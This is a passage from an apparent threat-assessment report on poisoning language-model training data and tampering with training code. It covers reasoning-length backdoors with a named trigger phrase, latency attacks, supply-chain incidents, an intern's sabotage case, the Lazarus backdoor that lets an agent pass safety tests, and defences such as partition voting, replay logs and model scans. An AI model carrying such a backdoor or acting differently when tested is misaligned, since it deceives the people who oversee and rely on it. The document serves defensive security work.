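Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often at length, before they answer, so extra text looks less suspicious. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can change only part of the fine-tuning data. The trigger is an oddly worded instruction, "Painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations." In each poisoned example, a long, empty passage comes before the correct reasoning. The researchers had a language model write candidate passages, score them for fluency and relevance, and improve them over several rounds.

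With 10 percent of the data poisoned, the trigger made a model with 7 billion parameters reason 17 times as long on a set of mathematics problems, and a model with 32 billion parameters reason 10 times as long. On easier problems, the increase reached 64 times in some tests. Accuracy on the easier problems didn't change for the two largest models but fell by more than 80 percent for two smaller ones, which users would notice. Liu and colleagues describe the answers as unaffected, which their results support only for some models.

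The example firm's contractor would struggle to copy this attack. The lowest share that Liu and colleagues tested would be 5,000 of the firm's examples, ten times as many as the contractor writes. The strongest version also needed inserted passages of more than 40,000 words each. Five hundred of these would contain about as much text as the firm's whole fine-tuning set, and a reviewer who sorted the examples by length would find them immediately.

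A smaller effect is easier to hide. In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor whose strength depends on how often a trigger word appears. They fine-tuned models on 100 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones, which added a round of unnecessary checking for each repetition of the word. On school mathematics problems, one model's average output rose from 135 tokens without the trigger to 315 with one trigger word and 458 with two. Accuracy also rose, from 66 to 80 percent, so a firm that monitored only the quality of the answers would see no sign of a problem.

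In a further test, 20 poisoned examples for each strength, mixed with 100 clean ones, were enough to plant the backdoor, though the poisoned examples made up more than a quarter of the data. Yi and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes the model, but their method changes only the data. Fine-tuning the model again on 100 new clean examples did not remove the backdoor. Much more clean data might remove it, but a firm that still has its pretrained parameters would be safer repeating the fine-tuning without the poisoned examples.

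Attackers can also lengthen reasoning without poisoning anything. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that the OverThink attack, which hides decoy puzzles in web pages, made models use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens. The prompts in *ReasoningBomb* (2026) produced an average of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary requests. Poisoning may be more reliable. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on one model, their backdoor at least doubled the usual length in 94 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for OverThink. An assessor still shouldn't attribute the whole risk of long answers to poisoning, since anyone who can send requests to the model may be able to lengthen its answers.

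### The price of a longer answer

An answer stretched from 500 to 16,000 tokens uses 32 times as many output tokens. If a million output tokens cost $10, its price rises from half a cent to 16 cents. The effect on the total bill depends on q, the share of answers that the attacker can stretch:

new bill / old bill = 1 + 31q

A service that gives a million 500-token answers a day pays $5,000 for them. If 1 percent of the answers grow to 16,000 tokens, the bill rises by 31 percent, or $1,550 a day. At that rate, the attack would take about 310 days to cost as much as the spoiled training run that the developer discovered after 10 days. The attacker would have to send 10,000 triggered requests every day or choose a trigger that ordinary users type.

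Customers who pay by the token bear this cost, and the provider may notice only when they complain. If customers pay a fixed subscription, the provider bears it. In both cases, long answers occupy processors that other users are waiting for. The maximum answer length limits the damage from each request, but providers have been raising it. Gao and colleagues give limits of 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16,384 for GPT-4o, so an answer that runs to the limit could use four times as many tokens on the newer model.

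## Ranking the threats by how likely they are

Attackers may be unlikely to attempt even an attack that would cost the example firm a great deal. Too few cases are known to support a probability estimate for any of these attacks, so the firm should rank its attackers and write down the reason for each rank. Colleagues can check a reason and correct it later, which they can't do with an invented figure such as 3 percent.

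### Four questions

The firm can take each attacker in turn and ask:

- Can he get access to something that the training run uses?
- Will his change survive what happens to it afterwards, such as filtering, review, software updates and later training?
- Can he gain from it? Revenge and political influence count as well as money, and some gains require access to the finished model.
- Would somebody notice in time to stop him, or trace the change to him afterwards?

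An attack can fail at any of these steps, so a threat's rank depends mostly on its hardest step. For example, a contractor with modest access and a grudge is a bigger threat than a cloud administrator with complete access but no motive.

The ranking also depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who can install software on the firm's machines may find it easy to steal passwords but hard to plant a useful backdoor. The firm should therefore make two rankings, one for changing the model's behaviour and one for stealing information or wasting computation.

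### Five attackers on the example firm

A stranger with a website can publish whatever he likes, but he needs to get enough of it into the dataset. By the earlier estimate, he would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents through comment sections. His hardest step is making the poison survive filtering and fine-tuning. Filters remove gibberish fairly easily, and the effect of fluent false claims faded after fine-tuning in some experiments. But he runs almost no risk, and he doesn't need access to the model if he only wants to promote a product or a political claim. The same pages may also reach every other developer who collects web text.

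A data contractor avoids most of the filters, and his examples arrive in the last stage of training, so no later training weakens them. About 90 poisoned examples were enough in several experiments, and he writes 500. He may have little to gain, because a backdoor is worth nothing to him unless he can use the finished model or somebody pays him. But only one contractor has to be dishonest, and the firm has 100 if each writes 500 examples.

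The maintainer of a training package can reach many firms at once, and so can anyone who steals the maintainer's account or takes over the system that builds the package. The attacker's code runs again during fine-tuning, so clean fine-tuning data wouldn't remove the effect. But the attacker doesn't know which firms will run the code or what their models will do, and so has less reason to plant a backdoor than to steal passwords or processor time, which are valuable whoever the victim is.

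An employee with access to the training scripts can keep a change in place for the whole run and hear whether his colleagues suspect anything. He may also have a personal motive, which the outsiders are unlikely to have. Fear of being caught is the main thing that might stop him, since only a few people could have made the change.

A cloud host may be able to alter both a customer's training data and its training program, and the customer would struggle to notice. The hosting company itself has a strong reason not to, because customers would leave if they found out. A single corrupt administrator is a more plausible attacker, but he would find it much easier to copy data than to plant a backdoor.

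| Attacker | Hardest step in changing the model's behaviour | Rank for changing behaviour | Rank for theft or waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data contractor | Gaining anything from it | 1 | 4 |
| Employee | Avoiding blame | 2 | 2 |
| Stranger with a website | Surviving filters and fine-tuning | 3 | 5 |
| Package maintainer, or someone using his account | Gaining from a model he knows nothing about | 4 | 1 |
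| Cloud host | Gaining enough to justify the risk | 5 | 3 |

Some of these ranks are close. The contractor ranks above the employee because the firm has more contractors and knows less about them. A firm with three trusted contractors and forty engineers who can edit the training scripts should reverse the two. The stranger is the most likely of the five to try, but ranks third because he is much less likely to succeed against this firm.

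### Attacks on machine-learning packages

In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index, the public site from which most Python users install software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch's nightly builds, the unfinished versions that the project publishes daily. Between 25 and 30 December, people who installed a nightly build on Linux with the usual installer received the malicious package in place of the real component. The PyTorch project reported that the package collected system details, password files and login keys and sent them to an outside server. Users of the stable version were not affected.

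The real component, Triton, is a compiler that prepares code for graphics processors. An attacker in that position could in principle have changed the calculations, but this one copied files.

Two years later, attackers compromised the build process of Ultralytics, a widely used package for training image-recognition models. They added a cryptocurrency miner to the published versions, but the public source code did not contain it. The maintainers withdrew the first bad versions within a day, but the attackers soon published two more using a credential that still worked. Ultralytics is itself a training program, so this attack fully fits the program-tampering threat model. The known effect was wasted computation, and nobody has reported that models trained with those versions were altered.

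The attacks of 2025 and 2026 follow the same pattern. In May 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found packages on PyPI that posed as tools for Alibaba's AI services and hid information-stealing code inside model files. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call language models from many suppliers, which collected passwords and cloud credentials. LiteLLM usually runs alongside finished models rather than in training, but a firm that had it installed on a training machine could have had the credentials for its data stolen.

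These attacks support ranking the maintainer first for theft and waste, although no rightful maintainer turned dishonest in any of them. The attackers impersonated a package, broke into a build system or used stolen credentials, so the firm learns more by asking how a project protects its accounts than by asking whether its maintainers are honest.

The attacks also support, though less strongly, his low ranking of attempts to change the model's behaviour. The attackers had passed the first step and could probably have passed the second, but they chose aims that would benefit them sooner.

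### Employees who damaged training runs

The best-known attack on model training came from inside a company. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu in August 2024. In *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, Wang and Jin report that the company alleged in a notice to staff that November that he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources and had altered code in June and July to disrupt a research project. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and asked for a public apology.

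ByteDance first said that the interference had not affected its online operations or other commercial projects, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). It also called rumours of more than 8,000 affected processors and losses in the millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", according to Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*. The US$1.1 million it claimed is still a large sum, enough to rent 1,000 processors for about 23 days at the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier.

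A Beijing court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the higher court had not ruled by mid-October 2026. Bloomberg saw the judgment and reported that he must also forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026). Tian says that the 500,000 yuan equals his wages plus some of the company's legal costs. If he is right, the award is a poor measure of how much computation the company lost.

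Tian and his former colleagues disagree about what he did. In a podcast in October 2026, Tian said he had stopped or frozen another intern's programs about five times in ten days, because that intern had been shutting down other people's work. Former colleagues replied with a public statement, which 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) describes. They claim the sabotage lasted from March to July and spread to the PyTorch code on shared machines, where it interfered with the random seeds, the gradients and the communication between processors. By their account, training of a video model called Goku at first broke down every day or two, and later couldn't keep running for three hours. They also say Tian attended the meetings where they tried to find the cause.

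Their statement is one side of a dispute, but engineers could plausibly mistake sabotage for bad luck. The same article cites Meta's account of training Llama 3, in which a run on 16,384 processors stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. According to the colleagues, one of them found the altered data-loading code by chance on 30 July.

If Tian's version is complete, the attack wasted computation and corrupted no model. If the colleagues are right, it also spoiled models during training. They also say he left a backdoor on a shared drive that would run any text in a certain folder as commands, which would have given him a way into the machines. Neither he nor the colleagues mention a backdoor in a model. ByteDance's account gives no reason to think that a damaged model reached customers.

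A criminal case in Beijing involved the deletion of training data, which is cruder damage than poisoning. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that an engineer deleted 89 terabytes of his company's files in September 2024, including training material and models. Prosecutors said he wanted storage space to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines. His department had moved to other servers and told staff that it would lose access to the old ones, but his account still worked. The deletion ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it, and he received a prison sentence of five years and ten months.

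Employees can also profit without changing anything. A US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

These three cases justify ranking employees high in the second list. The firm can learn less from them about backdoors, but they show how much the third question depends on private motives. An assessor who considered only money would have found no reason for an intern to disrupt his own team's research.

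### Strangers who try to influence models

There have been many attempts to poison models through their training data, but few have been confirmed to work. The largest campaign may be the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state propaganda in dozens of languages. Because the sites seem to have few human readers, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested in 2025 that they were meant for the programs that collect text for language models.

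NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. A later paper, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), reported that only 5 percent of the answers collected repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to the network. The references appeared mostly in answers about subjects that few reliable sources had covered.

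Neither result proves that anybody corrupted a trained model. A chatbot that searches the web can retrieve a propaganda page and repeat its claims without any change to the model's parameters. A tester could separate the two explanations by switching off the search and comparing the model with one trained before the articles appeared. Until somebody does this, the campaign counts as a probable attempt at data injection, and its effect on training is unknown.

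Some artists poison their own work with Nightshade, a tool that University of Chicago researchers released in January 2024. It changes a picture slightly so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong meaning for a word. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a large image model's response to a single prompt. The team reported 250,000 downloads in the first five days. No developer has publicly confirmed damage to a commercial model, and other researchers have since built LightShed, which detects and cleans such pictures. But artists can gain even if no model breaks, because developers who fear the poison may pay for pictures or filter more carefully.

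Spammers have a more direct motive. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts in a few months to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail. The filter learns from such reports, so the spammers were manipulating its training labels. They could also see at once whether their messages got through. If the example firm trains on user feedback, it should add its users as a sixth attacker and probably rank them above the stranger.

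In 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep corrupted an open model as a demonstration, not an attack. She trained it on malicious data until it wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run programs on the victim's machine. She needed ten poisoned examples, less than an hour and less than $100, according to Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*. She had done the work by July 2026, when Antipov (2026) reported it in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*.

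Paxton-Fear ran the training herself, so she already had access and had no reviewer to deceive. Her test is realistic for an attacker who publishes a poisoned model for others to download. It is less realistic for the contractor at the example firm, whose poisoned data would be mixed with tens of thousands of honest examples.

| Event | Side | Did it corrupt a trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly builds, 2022 | Program | None known; it stole files and login keys |
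| Ultralytics, 2024 | Program | None known; it used victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency |
| False Alibaba packages, 2025, and LiteLLM, 2026 | Software supply | None known; they stole information and credentials |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Program | Disputed; it disrupted training runs |
| Deleted files in Beijing, 2024 | Data and models | No; the engineer destroyed them |
| Pravda network | Data | Unproven; chatbots may have found the pages by searching |
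| Nightshade | Data | In experiments; no confirmed commercial case |
| Gmail spam reports, 2017–2018 | Data | Attempts confirmed, lasting damage not |
| Semgrep, 2026 | Data | Yes, the researcher's own copy |

### What practitioners say

Surveys could in principle reveal attacks that never reached the news. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry how they use it, and compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks, including poisoning and backdoors.

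All six were possible in some real setting. But the researchers also found that academic work often assumes too capable an attacker, such as one who knows things about the system that outsiders rarely learn. This supports asking about access first. However, the survey measured opportunities for attack, so an assessor can't use it to judge how often attackers take them.

In an earlier study of 28 organisations, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020), respondents chose data poisoning more often than any other attack as the one that would hurt them most. Twenty-five of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. An organisation without those tools might well fail to recognise an attack, so its fears are not based on much experience.

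IO, a company that sells compliance software, surveyed about 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States in 2025, and 26 percent said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the previous year. If this were accurate, hundreds of these organisations would have had a kind of attack that has almost no confirmed public cases. The survey is better evidence that managers worry about data poisoning than that attacks are this common. Some organisations may have kept real attacks secret, but others may have counted spam, bad data or suspicious chatbot answers as poisoning. Few could carry out the investigation needed to establish that someone poisoned a model on purpose.

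### Which of the two is likelier?

People who rank data injection first point out that anyone can publish a web page, and that a firm training on web text accepts material from millions of strangers. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, may not be breaking any law, and can try again after a failure. Experiments have also shown that some backdoors need only a few hundred documents, which removes the old objection that someone outside the firm could never supply enough.

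The argument for ranking program compromise first is that attackers have repeatedly got malicious code into packages that AI developers install. They needed no new research, because the same methods work against every other kind of software, and they made money immediately. A backdoor in a language model, by contrast, may take months to reach users and then fail to work.

Both arguments are sound, but the one about data is based on how many people could try to change a model's behaviour, while the one about packages is based on successful break-ins, nearly all of which had another aim. An assessor should worry more about the program if the concern is hostile code running on the training machines, and more about the data if the concern is somebody teaching the model something its developers didn't intend. Fine-tuning data is the greatest concern in the second case, because a dishonest supplier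 faces fewer obstacles than a stranger.

The remaining disagreement is over whether the people who now steal passwords will start to alter models. They already have the access, so the answer depends on what a corrupted model is worth to them. A backdoor is hard to sell if the model only answers questions, but in an agent that runs commands it could give the attacker control of every machine the agent works on. That control would be as useful as a stolen password and perhaps harder to revoke. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and saved models could lead coding agents to run malicious code. If the example firm turns its model into such an agent, it should move the package maintainer up the first list, because he ranked low mainly for lack of gain.

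### Attacks that nobody reported

The events above are only those that somebody discovered, understood and made public. Some kinds of attack are more likely than others to be reported this way, so ranking the threats by the number of known cases can give the wrong order even if every report is accurate.

Suppose that 20 firms have each trained a model with a working backdoor, and that each has a 5 percent chance of finding it and saying so. The chance that the public has heard of none of them is:

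(1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Now suppose that 20 packages contain code that steals passwords, and that each has a 50 percent chance of public discovery. The chance of hearing about none of them is about one in a million. The percentages are only illustrative, but malicious packages are probably easier to discover than backdoors. A stolen password causes trouble elsewhere, a mining program slows the machine, and thousands of people can examine a public package, while a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears.

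Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment with Lazarus, a method that edits fewer than ten rarely active units in a model's network. The agent then behaves normally in standard safety tests but runs an attacker's command when a trigger appears. Lazarus poisons the model by editing its saved parameters, so it needs neither poisoned data nor an altered training program, but backdoors from those sources can hide from testers in the same way.

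Microsoft has seen no attacker use the method, but this is only mildly reassuring because ordinary tests would probably miss it. The demonstration also doesn't show that such attacks are common. Kevin Kirkwood, a security officer at Exabeam, told ITPro that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence" (*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*).

If a firm's filters remove a stranger's poisoned pages, the firm has no reason to look for him, so nobody knows how many attempts at data injection have failed. There have probably been far more attempts than are known, even if successful attacks are rare.

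Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about employees. ByteDance made its first public statement only after a report about the intern had spread on WeChat, and the public learned of the deleted files in Beijing nearly two years later. Most firms would rather dismiss an engineer quietly than tell customers that he had spent weeks tampering with their training code. The example firm should therefore have more confidence in its ranks for theft and waste, where outsiders can often see the damage, than in its ranks for attacks that change a model's behaviour. One confirmed backdoor from a contractor or an altered library would be a better reason to revise the first list than ten more password thefts.

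## Choosing controls and testing whether they worked

The example firm can't afford every control. Most controls check only one thing, such as the stored data or the source code, so they miss attacks that change something else.

| Control | How it works | Against injected data | Against an altered program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Log who supplied and changed each item | Help trace bad examples after somebody finds one | Help only if they cover code too |
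| Content hashes | Reveal any later change to a file | Miss examples that were bad from the start | Miss code that was bad from the start |
| Filters and human review | Remove suspicious examples | Good against gibberish, weak against fluent text | No effect |
| Training by partition | Many models, each trained on part of the data, vote | A proven limit, for classifiers | No effect |
| Code review and two-person approval | A second person must accept each change | No effect | Good for the firm's own code, weak for libraries |
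| Pinned and signed packages | Install only exact versions from known publishers | No effect | Stop substitution, but not a bad version that the firm has pinned |
| Reproducible builds | Two parties build the same source and compare results | No effect | Reveal code that a build system added |
| Isolated machines | No internet access and few logins | Little effect | Stop theft, but not an altered loss |
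| Replay | Repeat part of the run with a clean program | No effect | Reveals code that behaved differently during the run |
| Scans of the finished model | Search for triggers or odd internal signals | Sometimes work | Sometimes work |

Hashes and provenance records work against both attacks only if the firm keeps them for both data and code. Scans of the finished model can detect either attack because both attackers have to leave a backdoor in it, but scans are among the least reliable controls in the table. They also can't detect data theft or wasted processor time.

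### Records, hashes and filters

Official advice concentrates on data. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a signed, append-only log of every change to the data. It also says that whoever revises a dataset should sign the new version, and that the training program's operators should check the database's certificate before each run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addresses the advice to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

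At the example firm, these measures would stop someone from changing a contractor's file after it arrives, but they wouldn't stop the contractor from submitting poisoned examples, which would have valid hashes and signatures. If a reviewer finds one bad example, the firm can use provenance records to remove all 500 examples by the same author and repeat the fine-tuning.

For web pages, the firm has no trusted original to hash. The NSA sheet suggests relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. This works against someone who controls a few sites, but not against a stranger who posts the same comment on thousands of pages. The sheet also recommends removing duplicates and near-duplicates, which would catch those comments but also remove the repetition that the agreement test depends on. A firm that wants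 to use both controls should count sources before it removes copies, and shouldn't count comments as independent sources.

The sheet also suggests adding more clean data so that the model "forgets" the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. That helps against general degradation, but it is poor advice against a backdoor with a rare trigger, as the 250-document experiments showed. The sheet treats a sudden change in a model's performance as a sign of attack and a gradual one as a sign that the world has changed, but a good backdoor doesn't change performance until somebody uses the trigger.

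The data sheet calls filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and doesn't prescribe a method. Its list of defences against poisoning has one item about securing training pipelines, which mentions tampering with datasets and parameters but not with training code. For general security, it refers readers to a longer NIST catalogue. A firm that used the sheet as its only checklist could therefore leave the loss code unprotected.

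Human review is the main defence against the contractor. A reviewer who reads 25 of his 500 examples instead of ten cuts the chance of missing all 90 poisoned ones from about 14 percent to less than 1 percent:

(410/500)²⁵ ≈ 0.007

A strange phrase in one example may look like a slip, but putting all 25 examples from one author side by side makes it easier to notice if the phrase is repeated.

### Training by partition

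*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a way of training classifiers that offers a guarantee, which filters and reviewers do not. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts, using only the content of that example. For pictures, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k. They trained a separate model on each part and classified each new picture by a vote of the models.

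An injected example goes into one part, so it can affect only one model. Suppose that 50 models vote, that 35 choose "cat" and 10 choose "dog", and that the other 5 choose something else. The attacker does best if each injected example lands in a different part and turns a vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog". Twelve examples change the result to 23 against 22, and "cat" still wins. With a thirteenth, "dog" could win by 23 to 22. The general formula is:

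number of examples that can't change the answer = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If a tie would go to the runner-up, the formula first subtracts one more vote, but the result here is still 12. The same limit covers deleted examples. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may move to another part. The attacker in this example could therefore alter up to six examples without changing the answer.

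The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the rule and chooses where each example goes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison.

This protection lowers accuracy. The last column of the table shows how many examples can be inserted or deleted with at least half of the test pictures still classified correctly.

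| Pictures | Parts | Accuracy, in percent | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9 | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4 | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7 | 5 |

Splitting the training data into more parts allows a larger possible voting margin, but each model learns from fewer examples. With 250 parts, each CIFAR-10 model had 200 pictures and was right only 35 percent of the time on its own, so the votes were too scattered to give a strong guarantee.

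Levine and Feizi also built a version for attackers who can change labels but not pictures. Each model learns from all the pictures, unlabeled, and from one part of the labels. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version was 89.0 percent accurate and withstood 392 changed labels. A firm that takes its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them could use it. The example firm can't, because its contractors write both the inputs and the labels.

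Later researchers improved the method without removing this trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models, in an arrangement that strengthens the guarantee. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n honest examples to get an answer right, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

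This guarantee would be hard to achieve for the example firm's pretraining. It can never exceed half the number of parts, so to withstand 250 documents the firm would need at least 500 models that all agree. Each would get 280 million tokens, enough for a model of about 14 million parameters at the firm's usual ratio. There is also no natural way to take a vote on free text, since 500 models would write 500 different answers.

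Fine-tuning offers a more practical use. The firm could divide its contractors, not their examples, into 50 groups and fine-tune a copy of the model on each group's work. A dishonest contractor could then affect only one copy, however many examples he wrote, unless he worked under several names. The firm would keep these copies internal, ask them multiple-choice questions, about competing products for example, and read the work of any group whose copy gave unusual answers. This would help detect bias that needs no trigger, but not a backdoor whose trigger the firm doesn't know.

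All these guarantees depend on the code that divides the data and trains the models. If an attacker changes one line so that every example goes into every part, a single poisoned example can affect all 50 votes. The attacker could also alter the loss code, which all 50 models share. Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds so that the original order of the data can't matter, but an altered data loader can rearrange the examples after they are sorted. Differential privacy's guarantee can also fail if an attacker changes the training code.

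### Protecting the program

Known attacks on software packages show what each program control would have stopped. One control is pinning, which means installing a package only in an exact version with a known hash. With pinning, the installer would have rejected the false torchtriton package, because its contents didn't match the real component. But the victims were installing unfinished builds that change every day, and few people pin those.

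Pinning would have protected a firm from the Ultralytics attack only if the firm had pinned an earlier version. A signature might not have helped, because the attackers had compromised the process that produced the official package. A reproducible build, in which the same source code always gives exactly the same package, would have exposed the added miner, because an outsider could have rebuilt the package and compared it with the official one.

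A waiting period takes less effort. The Ultralytics maintainers withdrew the first bad versions within a day, so a firm that waited a week before installing any new version would have avoided them. The firm would have to make exceptions for urgent security fixes.

Two-person approval prevents anyone from changing the training program alone, but only if the approved code is the code that runs. Tian Keyu's former colleagues claim that he altered the PyTorch code on shared machines, where reviewers of the team's own scripts would not have seen the change. Before each run, the example firm should rebuild the software on its rented processors from approved files and compare the hashes of the installed libraries with a list kept elsewhere. A coding agent may propose changes, but it shouldn't count as either of the two people.

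Isolation limits what altered code can do. Without internet access, it can't send out the training data or download half a million poisoned documents, but it can still alter the loss, waste processor time or hide records in the saved parameters. Isolation also doesn't stop the cloud provider's administrators, who control the underlying machines.

A few test cases with known answers can expose a crude alteration to the loss. For example, if the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.25, the loss has to be 1.39. Code that activates only late in training would pass, because the test runs on a new model. To catch it, the firm has to check what happened during the real run.

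### Replaying a training run

Training can be checked like long arithmetic, by repeating some of the steps. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a log for this purpose. It contains the parameters at regular intervals, the identity and hash of every example used between them, and the settings. A checker loads one saved set of parameters, trains on the listed examples and compares the result with the next saved set:

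accept if distance(replayed parameters, saved parameters) < δ

The checker needs the tolerance, δ, because the same program can give slightly different results each time. Processors add numbers in varying orders and round as they go, and each small difference affects the next step. Jia and colleagues measured the difference on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently from different starting points. When they repeated a single step on CIFAR-10, the difference was about 0.001. When they repeated all 200 epochs with the same data, order and starting parameters, it was 0.955, nearly as large as between unrelated models. Software settings that reduce randomness cut this to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. The log therefore needs to include many points from which the checker can restart.

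The example firm could save its model every 1,000 steps, or 140 times in pretraining. At 4 bytes per number, the parameters take up 28 gigabytes. An optimizer that keeps two running averages per parameter raises the size of each save to 84 gigabytes, so the full log of 140 saves would need about 12 terabytes. Replaying one stretch of 1,000 steps costs about $59, based on the earlier estimate of $8,200 for pretraining.

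| Replayed stretches, out of 140 | Cost | Chance of including one altered stretch | Chance if 14 are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $59 | 0.7 percent | 10 percent |
| 10 | $590 | 7 percent | 66 percent |
| 140 | $8,200 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

An attacker who changes the loss only for the last 1,000 steps would probably escape a check of ten random stretches of training. The firm should therefore always check the last few stretches, where he has the most reason to act. To save money, Jia and colleagues check the largest updates in each epoch, because they expect forgers to leave unusually large ones. Someone who adds a backdoor loss may not leave any unusually large updates, so the firm should choose the other stretches at random.

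The checker also needs a clean copy of the program. If the altered library is installed on the checking machine too, the replay will repeat the attack and match the original run perfectly. The firm should build the checking software separately, preferably with an older version of each library or a second implementation of the loss. But different software rounds numbers differently, so the firm would have to raise the tolerance, which would let an attacker make larger changes without being caught.

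Jia and colleagues designed their log mainly for people who want to prove that they trained a model, or who give work to untrusted machines. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest trainer can pass the check with little computation and without honest training, and that nobody can yet build a provably secure version. This matters a great deal to a customer who outsources training and receives the log with the model, but less to the example firm if the log goes straight to storage that nobody working on the run can alter.

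### Checking a trainer's claims about the data

A customer may want to confirm that an outside trainer used the agreed data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes checks that use as little as 1.3 percent of the original computation. For a run the size of the example firm's, that would cost about $107.

One check uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For each example, the checker computes:

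memorisation = average loss on unused examples − loss on this example

In tests on GPT-2 and the Pythia models, the value was on average highest in the first saved model after the example appeared, then slowly declined. If a trainer claims to have used certain documents at a certain point and the value doesn't jump there, the claim is probably false.

The check can also estimate how much of the claimed data the trainer left out. It uses a threshold set so that 10 percent of unused examples have a smaller jump in memorisation. Examples that the model trained on should seldom fall below this threshold. If 2 percent of the claimed examples do, the trainer left out at most about 2/10, or 20 percent, of them. If 6 percent do, the limit rises to 60 percent.

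Choi and colleagues also have the trainer commit in advance to the random seed and the order of the data. Otherwise the trainer could search for a seed or order that makes a false account of the training fit the finished model. They don't claim that their checks are provably secure, and they say that any check that takes much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs in only a few examples, such as 250 poisoned documents among the firm's 140 billion tokens.

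*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a method that removes the need for a tolerance. The trainer calculates at higher precision than necessary, rounds after the intermediate steps, and records which way to round numbers that lie close to a boundary. Without these records, if one processor computed 1.4999 and another 1.5001, rounding to a whole number would give 1 on the first and 2 on the second. An auditor who follows the records gets exactly the same model on different hardware.

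"Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism" reports that training an image model and a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 gave identical results on three types of Nvidia processor. The method needs much less time and storage than cryptographic proofs of training. But the auditor still has to repeat the training, and the example firm's model is 60 times the size of the largest model tested.

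A match in any of these replays is evidence about the program only and does not show that the data are good. If a contractor's poisoned examples are in the dataset, an honest trainer will train the model on them, an honest checker will repeat the calculation, and the two models will match.

### Searching the finished model

Scans are attractive because the firm doesn't need to know how an attacker got in. One type searches for the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does for image models. Text is harder to search because a program can adjust pixels gradually but can only swap whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible one-token triggers and 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

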